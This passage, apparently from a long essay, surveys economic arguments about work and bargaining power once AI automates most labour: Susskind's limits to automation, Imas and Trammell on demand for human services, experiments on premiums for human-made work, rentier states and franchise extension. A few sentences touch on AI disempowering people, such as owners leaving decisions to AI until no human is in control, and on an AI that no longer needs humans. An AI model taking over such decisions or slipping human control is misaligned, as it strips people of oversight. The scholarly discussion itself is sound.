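The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why some paid tasks might remain for people even then. He calls them limits to automation.

One is comparative advantage. Susskind asks us to imagine that Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer. He should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, machines could be better than people at everything and still be worth more in some jobs than in others. While machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them where they outdo people most and leave the other jobs to people.

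Comparative advantage can keep people employed without paying them enough to live on, because pay for these jobs falls as machines get cheaper, as the invented servant's pay did. Susskind has built models in which people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages reach zero. Wages hold up in some other economists' models, but this can depend on the economy continuing to create new tasks that suit people.

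Buyers may also prefer a person to a machine. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, who had wondered whether anyone would go on paying to watch human players. By 2022 chess was more popular than it had been for fifty years, because people enjoy seeing what a human mind can do. Susskind thinks empathy can matter in the same way. A dying person may want company from someone who feels for them, which is different from wanting good care. But he warns that professionals often mistake their usual way of doing a job for what their clients want from it. Shoppers accepted automated checkouts and taxpayers accepted tax software, though both used to deal with a friendly person.

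Finally, many people believe that a person should make certain decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon or send someone to prison, perhaps because only a person can be held responsible for the result. Susskind expects this belief to last only among those who would want a human judge no matter how much better a machine's verdicts became. Tastes could change too, and he thinks people might even come to prefer machine-written music.

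The moral belief that a judge or doctor should be human can become a law that obliges owners to employ one, but an owner is free to lose his taste for human work. Even so, most of the argument in 2026 was about taste, because taste could in principle support far more jobs than moral belief.

### The relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for the AI company Google DeepMind, argued in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that taste could keep a great many people in work. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. His examples include bespoke tailors, live performers, nurses, teachers, therapists and hotel staff. He points out that Starbucks spent years automating its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

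Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap, as tractors did with food. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. People could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things, which created other jobs. Economists attribute such shifts to price effects, in which spending moves because one thing has become cheaper relative to another, and income effects, in which it moves because people are richer and want different things. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in 2021 that income effects explain more than 75 per cent of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services. If AI lets everyone's money buy more, Imas reasons, spending should move again, towards services in which a person is part of what the customer is buying, much as Ricardo had thought machinery might bring more work for servants.

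The 75 per cent estimate is good evidence that richer people want different things, but it doesn't show whether they want other people to provide those things. Services grew in a period when people had to provide most of them, so a family that ate out more often was employing cooks and waiters whether or not it cared that they were human.

How the rich spend today is more direct evidence. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas adds that billionaires, who could have anything a machine makes, buy handmade clothes and food picked and cooked by hand. But most households in the top fifth presumably live on salaries. Unlike owners, they may buy services to free up time for work, as in Mazzolari and Ragusa's model.

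To explain why the rich wouldn't tire of being served, Imas draws on the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things largely because other people want them. In experiments Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, would not be able to have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Desire based on comparison has no natural end, because there is always someone else to compare oneself with.

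Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Bids for a human-made print were 44 per cent higher when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-made print, they were 21 per cent higher. Imas concludes that people see anything AI helped make as endlessly reproducible, however few copies exist.

These percentages measure how much being the only copy adds to a print's price. They don't measure how much more people will pay for a person's work than for a machine's, although Imas says human-made prints did sell for much more when each was unique. The experiment is also more encouraging for painters than for nurses, because a painter can sell a picture that nobody else will own, but few patients would pay a nurse extra just because other patients couldn't have her care.

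### Do buyers really pay more for human work?

In *Struggle Premium*, a 2026 survey, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for AI work. In an exercise described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent below art labelled as human-made. But they rated the human-labelled art as more creative and valuable only when they saw it next to AI-labelled art.

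People's preference for human work has been weaker in their behaviour than in their opinions. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it rated it significantly lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much, and do as much work, to read the end.

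The largest test, Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026), is also the most discouraging for human creators. It set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 people. Designers improved a plain game, something like Tetris or Pong, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI that wrote the code. Other participants said how much, up to a dollar, they would pay to play the improved game instead of the plain one, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. An AI also designed games by itself, from a single standard instruction and without being able to test the result.

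In the first round, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs had expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents.

Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game and did not tell others. If buyers cared about human work for its own sake, the AI's lead should have shrunk among those who knew. The lead was 6.0 cents among those who knew and 6.8 cents among those who didn't, a difference well within what chance could produce. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they recalled them correctly 93 per cent of the time. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

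Paying a few cents for a minute's play is very different from commissioning a portrait, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers might care more if they knew the maker. An AI also wrote the code for every game, including those with a human label. If AI involvement alone makes a thing feel reproducible, as Imas found with prints, it may have removed the premium for human design before the sale began. The experiment is strong evidence about creative work that people now do with AI tools, but weak evidence about wholly handmade objects and even weaker evidence about nursing or teaching.

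People seem willing to pay more for human-made work when it is a unique physical object, especially if they also see a machine-made alternative. The studies found little sign of this for stories and games. They all asked ordinary people about small sums, and nobody knows what someone with a thousand times the average income would pay.

### Trammell and the Mongolian singers

Earlier in 2026, Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, had argued in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that a taste for human work would probably slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has long been around 60 per cent. Imas's essay was partly an answer to Trammell, who replied in the comments beneath it.

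Trammell begins with the best case for human work. Suppose a person's satisfaction, $u$, depends on machine-made goods, $K$, and human services, $L$:

$$u = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give a person, however many they have. $K$ can grow without limit because machines can multiply, but $L$ can't exceed one worker per person. In a competitive market, the price of each thing follows the satisfaction that one more unit of it brings. With $L$ set at 1, the formula gives these shares of spending for human services.

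| Machine-made goods per person | Human share if $N$ stays at 1 | Human share if $N$ rises in step with $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99% | 9% |

If $N$ stays fixed, people consume machine-made goods until one more is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on each other's work, such as concerts and football matches. If $N$ keeps rising because inventors keep coming up with better goods, one more machine-made good is worth as much as ever, and the share of spending that goes to people shrinks.

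Trammell thinks $N$ has always risen and will keep rising. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, he writes, could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend everything else on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians still spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. He also cites Coca-Cola, whose original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. The company can limit supply and many people still prefer the taste, but the drink's share fell because rival firms kept inventing others.

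He argued to Imas that at any given moment the rich spend more than the poor on human performers, and that this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. We are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share we spend on performers is still close to zero. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 per cent. So we can learn little from today's billionaires about how ordinary people will spend when they are as rich. Nobody could have worked out what an American on $40,000 a year now spends on human services by studying a rich man in medieval England.

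Smith's account of lords who gave up their retainers for buckles supports him. The decline of domestic service as America grew richer is weaker evidence, because it owed much to falling inequality and better jobs elsewhere. If a few owners received most of the income and nobody else had good alternatives, both changes would reverse. People would be cheap to hire, and the owners might employ more of them than twentieth-century history suggests.

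Trammell has other arguments that don't depend on new inventions. Enjoying another person's work takes time, which is limited. He expects most passengers to prefer a driverless taxi to a free one with a driver, much as few people would now travel by horse even if it were free. Once machines cook better than people, every meal a person cooks takes the place of a better one. The rich will also bid for other things that stay scarce, such as beaches, old paintings and clear flight paths for private jets. They may spend heavily on contests such as lawsuits, advertising campaigns and wars, in which each side buys more machinery because the other has.

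Some owners may not want to spend at all. Trammell suggests that rich people increasingly compete over what they own, so that a rocket company now serves the purpose that a monument or an entourage once did. In a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires fighting instructors and dancers but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, which uses it to build data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and so, in the long run, own the most. Imas replied that most great fortunes have ended up being spent on libraries and other ways of winning admiration. Trammell thinks this happened because the owners died and left their money to heirs who squandered it or foundations that spent it.

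Even so, Trammell thinks wages could well rise, because even a tiny share of an enormous output can be a good income, though he also thinks they could fall to zero. He also admits that he may be wrong about the share. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and perhaps no amount of effort will ever produce a robot footballer they would rather watch than Messi.

### Doctors instead of ballerinas

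Imas had two answers. The first is that performers are the wrong test. He told Patel to think of a doctor, who now spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If AI takes over everything else, including the diagnosis, a patient may still want a person to explain it and offer support, and that would become the doctor's job. If the relational sector includes work like this, it is already huge, since education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

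The second answer is that the medieval rich had to hire people because machines couldn't make what they wanted. Today's rich can buy a machine-made version of almost anything and still pay for human work, which is why Imas thinks their habits are informative.

The first answer is the better one, and Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the sector's share may have grown a good deal. But most of those 50 million people are also needed for the work itself. Patients have always had to pay a human doctor because nobody else could tell them what was wrong. We will learn how much of a doctor's fee pays for knowledge and how much for company only when the knowledge costs almost nothing. Imas told Patel that economists don't have the figures. To get them, they would have to ask people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and then what they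 would pay to have a person do one of the tasks.

The two men disagree less about the labour share than they seem to. Imas says that it may well shrink, and that owners of land, energy and computing power could take a great deal of income. He claims only that the share won't shrink to nothing, and he says his argument works best for rich countries. Countries that live by making goods for rich ones could be much worse off.

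### Who would be paying

Imas's argument depends on people getting richer, but cheap goods don't make a person richer if he has lost his income. If machines do all productive work, the money to pay people has to come first from whoever owns the machines.

In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) expect a market for verifiably human work, paid for "by the beneficiaries of the capital share itself". They forecast that AI will remove the scarcity that made ordinary office and creative work valuable. Most of the money would then go to the owners of AI infrastructure, and a smaller amount would go to workers hired for their human presence. They think these workers may earn high fees but doubt that there can be many of them. Much of the middle class would neither sell such work nor be able to afford it.

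Buyers often can't tell whether a person did the work, so they would also need proof. McGurk and Khachaturov worry that online platforms will supply that proof and keep much of the premium for human work. A worker who left a platform would leave her record behind, so she would depend on the platform much as a Victorian maid depended on her last mistress for a reference. McGurk and Khachaturov want workers to own these records and be able to take them to other platforms, and they don't want proof of human work to become an excuse for constant surveillance.

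AI could have only a few owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts from the fact that everyone has exactly one brain, so the ability to do mental work is spread fairly evenly. Wealth is spread much less evenly, and control of AI services less evenly still, because few firms can afford to train the most advanced models. Imas suggested to Patel that AI could instead enrich its users far more than the companies that supply it, as electricity did, particularly if freely available models stay only a few months behind the best.

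An invented example shows what is at stake if ownership does stay narrow. Suppose that 1 per cent of people own all the machines and receive everything the machines produce. They spend 5 per cent of it on human services. The other 99 per cent of people have no other income. If $g$ is output per head as a multiple of today's, and $s$ is the share that owners spend on people, everyone else's average income, measured in today's output per head, is

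$$\frac{s \times g}{0.99}$$

If $s$ is 5 per cent, the other 99 per cent of people receive on average about 5 per cent of mean output per head. The table compares this with today.

| Output per head | Owners spend 5% on people | Owners spend 2.5% | Owners spend 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times today's | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 20 times today's | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 100 times today's | 5.05 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

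If output is 20 times today's and the owners spend 5 per cent of their income on human services, people without machines live on about today's average income. That is more than the average person now earns from work, since only about 60 per cent of income is paid for work. But if the owners' taste for human services weakens and they spend only 2.5 per cent, everyone else's income halves, while the owners would barely notice the change.

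The 5 per cent is a guess, and the evidence on human premiums doesn't show whether it should be 1 or 20. The example also assumes that nobody but the owners has a house, savings or a pension, though Trammell told Patel that even small savings could grow very fast in such an economy. It leaves out taxes and benefits, and with them any political power the 99 per cent still had. It counts only money from owners, but people would also cut one another's hair and teach one another's children. That work would make their lives better but wouldn't bring them any more of what the machines produce. If owners bid up the price of land, an income equal to today's might not cover the rent on the same home.

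An average also doesn't show how the money is divided. Each owner in the example has 99 other people to support. If they all worked a 40-hour week, he would be buying nearly 4,000 hours of human service every week, and a week has only 168 hours. Gardeners, tailors and orchestras can do much of their work without him present. Even so, he might well prefer to spend the same total on ten people and nothing on the other 89, which would leave the average unchanged.

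### Versailles and the West End

Suppose the money did reach most people. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, asks what life would be like if relationships were the main thing left to trade. She thinks the predictions of such a society are probably right, but she doesn't look forward to it.

Her first comparison is with the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. Courtiers got land and lucrative posts through people they knew, not by working for pay, and they spent their days finding out who was in favour. The duke of Saint-Simon, whose memoirs are the most famous record of the court, devoted much of his life to disputes over rank, such as who could wear which hat in front of a duke. Collier finds much the same life in St Petersburg in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon.

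Collier's second case is a group of rich women whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in an American city in the early 1980s. Their husbands had jobs or managed the family money, and only one of the women had paid work. They sat on the boards of hospitals and orchestras and raised money from one another's friends. Few seemed to mind whether this work did any good, and one spoke of "that illusion of being useful". Collier thinks their lives were pleasant but narrow. They belonged to the same clubs, and a woman who had married into one of the city's oldest families twenty years earlier still called herself an outsider.

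Collier therefore warns that when people's standing depends on belonging to a group, they start to police who may join and how members behave. A job, by contrast, lets people earn respect for what they do from others who needn't like them or know their families. She borrows an idea from Smith and other Scottish thinkers that markets made real friendship possible, because people who could support themselves no longer had to choose their friends for protection.

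The comparison with Versailles fits some kinds of relational work better than others. A good therapist with forty patients can lose one without much harm, as Smith's jeweller could lose a customer. One of an owner's 99 dependants is closer to a courtier, though Saint-Simon was already a duke and would not have gone hungry if he lost favour.

Collier's last case is a poorer, warmer community, the Italian Americans of Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the late 1950s. They took whatever jobs they could get, thought little about them, and spent their evenings talking with relatives and childhood friends. They looked after one another, but they also bullied boys who did too well at school, and when one family moved to a better suburb, its old friends stopped visiting. The West Enders didn't want to leave when the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, but they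 distrusted anyone who tried to lead them and never managed to organise, and their homes were torn down and replaced with luxury flats.

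## Bargaining power if owners need little labour

The West Enders failed to save their homes even though they had votes and did jobs that somebody needed done. Several writers think people would be much weaker than that if AI did most of the work. Their argument goes like this:

1. The owners of AI will need little human labour.
2. Ordinary people have power, at work and in politics, largely because others need them.
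3. If nobody needs them, they will have to rely on the owners' taste for human work, on the owners' generosity, or on the law.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states build schools and keep honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and that technology firms do their programmers' laundry because they need programmers. A government or firm that could get the same income from AI would not have these reasons, they argue. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody in power will gain by funding the schools. In an earlier essay, Laine argued that neither hard work nor starting a business would make a poor person rich in such an economy. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is a reply to that essay.

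In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways people keep states and economies working for them. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and they also have influence without trying, because a state that ruins its people loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and his colleagues expect both to weaken together, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. They also think owners might leave so many decisions to AI that no human is really in control.

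In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman estimate that 3 per cent of Americans are in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital. These people would have something to fall back on if their salaries disappeared. Most others would not, since 60 per cent of American households have negligible income from capital, according to the essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

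### Will owners stop needing people?

In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, Kuttner (2026) recalls that the economist Wassily Leontief imagined an economy so automated that it needed only one worker, to flip the switch. The United States is far from that. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (International Business Times, December 2026). This share excludes self-employed people's earnings, which helps explain why it is below the usual labour-share figure of about 60 per cent.

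Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects workers' share of income to fall faster. AI companies are drawing investment away from houses and factories and into data centres, which cost a great deal and employ very few people. He predicts slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. Workers' share had already been falling for 25 years, so AI can't explain all of the decline. Workers seem to be losing bargaining power, but they still have a lot of it, because firms that pay out half of the country's income to employees still need them badly.

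Owners could still need people for bottlenecks, the steps in production that only a person can do. Suppose that building a house takes ten steps and machines do nine of them almost for free. If the tenth takes a person a day, the number of houses depends on the number of workers, so builders will bid against one another to hire them. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thinks this is roughly how machines have affected wages so far. As hammers become more plentiful, the value of a worker rises relative to that of a hammer. He expects inequality to grow once machines can work without people. A bottleneck also gives bargaining power only to the people who can do that step, and only until a machine can do it.

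Comparative advantage, which Susskind illustrates with Messi leaving the knitting to others, could keep people in work even without bottlenecks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises the economics writer Noah Smith's view that most people might even keep well-paid jobs while the supply of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception if owners can turn energy into more computing power, because they may then profit by taking the resources that keep people alive, much as Ricardo's farmer gave the men's food to horses.

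Even if people keep their jobs, they may have little bargaining power. Mohseni cites research by the economist Pascual Restrepo, who finds that once machines can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If a dollar's worth of computing does an hour's work, an hour's work earns a dollar, and an owner who loses the worker can replace that hour for the same dollar.

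### How much need is enough?

Mohseni also worked out how much owners must depend on people before both sides can gain from a deal. His model is of humanity and AI, but he notes that if AI remains a tool, the other side is whoever controls it, so the version below is about owners.

There is one unit of resources, such as land and energy. People get a share $x$ and the owners use the rest. If people get at least a minimum share $\bar{x}$, they can go on working and the owners' machines run at full productivity. If they get less, productivity drops to a fraction $\theta$ of its full level. When $\theta$ is 0, the machines are useless without people, and when it is 1, the owners don't need people.

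Suppose the owners care only about their own output. If they do without people, they keep all the resources and produce $\theta$. If they give people $x$, they produce $1 - x$. They gain from a deal only if $1 - x$ is larger than $\theta$. People, for their part, are better off than before AI only if they get more than some share $x_h$. Both sides can therefore gain only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

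If AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, people need a fifth as much to live as well as before, so $x_h$ is 0.2. If the minimum that keeps them working is 0.1, a deal can benefit both sides only while the owners would produce less than 80 per cent of full output on their own. This condition depends only on how well the owners can manage without people, not on how powerful the machines are.

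If the owners don't need people at all, people can keep their old standard of living only if they are able to do enough damage, which in this example means destroying more than a fifth of what the owners could produce. Mohseni assumes that doing that much damage gets harder as AI improves. People might accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before AI, because refusing would be worse still. The families who took two acres on the Sutherland coast made such a bargain.

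Everyone else's livelihood then depends on how much the owners care about them. Mohseni shows that if owners always want more, then as AI improves they have to care more and more to keep giving land away, because each acre could have produced more for them. The assumption that owners always want more seems fair for an owner who wants to settle other planets, but it is less convincing for one who wants a comfortable life and already has it.

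### Why the rich shared the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would then tax them, because they feared revolution. In their account, promising payments instead would not have worked, because the poor could threaten revolt only during a crisis and had no reason to believe the payments would continue afterwards. The vote let them keep claiming a share in quiet years.

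Suppose the rich can hand over at most $T$ a year, that a revolt is possible in a fraction $q$ of years, and that people value next year's money at $\beta$ times this year's. In a year of unrest, a promise to pay whenever a revolt is possible is worth

$$T + \frac{\beta q T}{1 - \beta}$$

Suppose the yearly transfer to the poor, $T$, is 100 and the discount factor, $\beta$, is 0.95. A vote that secures the transfer every year is worth 2,000 to the poor. A promise that pays 100 now, and later only in years when revolt is possible, is worth 1,050 if revolt is possible every other year on average, but 290 if it is possible only one year in ten. If a revolution would be worth 800 to the poor, the rich can prevent it with promises where unrest is common, but they have to share the vote where it is rare.

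Suppose the rich have machines that can fight and police, and a revolution is worth only 200 because it would probably fail. Even the promise worth 290 is then enough to prevent one, and the rich have no reason to concede the vote. If a revolution is worth nothing, they don't have to promise anything.

Some evidence supports this account. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions elsewhere in Europe. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that governments built welfare states to hold off socialism. He argues that capable AI and robots would give elites reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

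Fear may not have been the only motive, though. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) argues that many members of the British elite wanted a wider vote because it would make politicians spend on things like clean water instead of favours.

People in democracies also have the vote already, so an elite would have to take it away. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay named after Smith's remark that we don't owe our dinner to the butcher's kindness, argues that a basic income paid for by AI's owners would rest on that kind of kindness. One reader replied that states collect taxes by threatening force, and that workers' 60 per cent share of income isn't the main reason American democracy survives. Capitalists depend on the state too, since most of what they own is theirs only because courts and police enforce their title to it. The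 essayist answered that inertia might keep institutions going for a while after people are no longer needed.

Another reader pointed out that anyone plotting a coup today has to recruit many people, any of whom might tell the police, whereas one person in full control of an AI army wouldn't have to tell anyone. This risk is a better reason to worry than the fall in labour's share. But it depends on who commands the machines, which a state could decide by law while it still commands human soldiers.

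### Pensioners and samurai

Hundreds of millions of people already live well without anyone needing their work. Most pensioners will never be employed again, yet they keep their incomes and have more political influence than most people. The Census Bureau found that 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 American presidential election, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. In almost every year since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension by the highest of earnings growth, price inflation or 2.5 per cent.

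The comparison with pensioners has limits. The workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI owners would not expect to become poor. Pensioners are also a minority, while people without work could be nearly everyone. They would have far more votes, but their money would have to come from a few owners with a strong interest in not paying. Still, pensions show that people can keep power through votes and a widely shared belief that they have earned their income. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the general point that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

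Japan's samurai, a hereditary class of warriors who lived on stipends, are a less comforting example. Carvalho notes that they quickly lost their place once peasant conscripts with rifles could beat them. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds, and the next year its conscripts defeated a samurai rebellion. The samurai had held far higher status than any pensioner, but Japan had no elected parliament where they could defend their income.

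### What oil states show

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on their people's work. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some evidence that oil money lets governments tax little and spend freely, which reduces demands for a say in government, and that it pays for larger security forces. Oil wealth also creates few of the industrial and office jobs that helped people elsewhere become better organised and harder to ignore.

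Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that comparing different countries can mislead, because an oil-rich monarchy might have been a monarchy without oil. They followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests more oil went with more democracy.

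Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined these results in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, though not before. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oilfields. This fits Drago and Laine's argument quite well, since oil reduces a ruler's need for his citizens' taxes only if the money reaches him.

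Oil seems to have kept dictators in power more often than it has destroyed democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Being a democracy first does not always protect a country, though. Venezuela's democracy broke down after four decades of competitive elections.

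Rulers who don't need their people's work sometimes look after them anyway. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, wrongly groups Oman and Saudi Arabia with countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

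Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used schools and hospitals to win people over. In their worldwide comparison, oil states became more generous when rebels tried to take over the central government. So Omanis had bargaining power because they could revolt, even though their rulers didn't need their labour. If AI owners had robot soldiers, they could put down revolts more easily, and people could lose that power.

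Workers an economy needs still have little power if they are easy to replace and have no right to stay. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Both economies would stop without them, but an employer can replace any one of them and the state can send them home. Citizens live far better, though the oil industry hardly needs their work.

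### Rival owners, shares and taxes

Owners may not act together. Milanović, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, imagines a large "surplus population" living on benefits and streamed entertainment beneath a small class of "techno-lords". He suggests that some of these lords might lead the discontented against their rivals, as ambitious men did when the Roman republic fell. People would then be worth something to an owner as supporters, although the Romans who backed such men came to be ruled by an emperor.

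Competition could also protect ordinary politics. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if several firms or many smaller groups control AI, none may be able to overthrow the government, and voters could keep taxing them all. The tax wouldn't have to be huge to shrink the largest fortunes relative to the economy. Suppose the economy and an owner's wealth both grow by 20 per cent a year, and the owner spends nothing. A tax that cuts the growth of his wealth to 18 per cent would halve it relative to the economy in about 40 years.

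Another possibility is to make everyone an owner. ZNetwork reports that in May 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered the state to look into what he calls universal basic capital. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI. Norway's fund is an example of how much broad ownership can pay, since spending 3 per cent of it a year would come to about $9,000 for every Norwegian.

But ownership may not protect people who have no other power. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that neither property nor shares in AI companies will save anyone, including billionaires. A share is a claim that somebody has to enforce. Even large landowners can lose their property, as some forty Highland chiefs did after Culloden. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key needed to command the AI, though its author doesn't know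 how to make this work.

Owners might keep other people supplied with money out of self-interest, because firms need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines how automation could hurt the owners of capital as well as workers. Drago and Laine reply that owners could trade land, energy and computing power with one another and use what they make for their own projects, so they wouldn't need other people as customers.

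The timing of a tax or a public fund therefore matters a great deal. *Position* calls for an AI tax before governments lose their reason to pass one. Workers may be slow to push for it because, according to The New Republic, office workers are among the least likely to think of themselves as labour until they lose their jobs. The economist Joseph Stiglitz worries that technology billionaires who want smaller government are weakening the only body that could manage the change (Fortune, 2026). However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. People who saw their jobs disappearing might well interrupt that improvement by voting, if not by protesting.

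### The founders' pledges

Some AI founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their shares, according to "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." (Fortune, October 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Its signatories make a moral but not legally binding promise to give away more than half of their wealth.

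If such gifts became an important source of income, the people living on them would be in a patronage economy. The donor would choose the causes and could change his mind. Anthropic's founders can give away their shares without giving up control, because a single share, held through their jointly owned company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. They lose this vote only after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. The people who receive the gifts have no say in the founders' vote or the trust.

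OpenAI has already changed the terms of a much larger promise. It once capped its investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, with the rest to go to a nonprofit. Astral Codex Ten guessed that the plan was to pay the public a basic income, though the nonprofit's exact purpose was never clear. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the company instead. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. The public didn't choose these causes, excellent as they may be, and had no way to hold OpenAI to the earlier plan.

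Gifts on this scale can still do a lot of good for people who could never have bargained for anything, such as children with malaria, but they are too small to replace wages. A gift of $100 billion, divided equally among everyone alive, would give each person a single payment of about $12.

### How AI differs from the older cases

Owners in all the older cases needed some labour. A duke could do without his painter, but not without tenants who paid him rent. AI owners might need nobody, which would leave people with less to bargain with. But needing labour also gave owners a reason to keep people from leaving, using scrip, company leases and visas tied to one employer. Mohseni mentions the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them, and the same could be true of owners who no longer need workers. The Sutherland estate suggests otherwise, because its owners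 no longer needed the tenants but wanted the land they lived on.

Many dependants could also leave for jobs in a growing part of the economy. Housemaids gained most when factories, shops and offices were hiring, and it is hard to say where people would go if machines could do the new jobs too. The relational sector is the most likely place, but the same owners might provide most of the money there too.

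Rulers used to need soldiers, and ordinary families got something in return for supplying them. Highland tenants, for example, got leases for their sons' service. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than other countries did. People believed that the rich should pay more tax if the poor had to fight. If machines did the fighting, that argument would no longer apply.

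Unlike any earlier patron, AI owners could be rich enough to support everyone at little cost to themselves. Lodovico Gonzaga liked Mantegna but couldn't pay him. In the hypothetical economy with 20 times today's output, 5 per cent of the owners' income was enough to give everyone else today's average income. Both voluntary support and a tax would therefore cost owners less than ever before.

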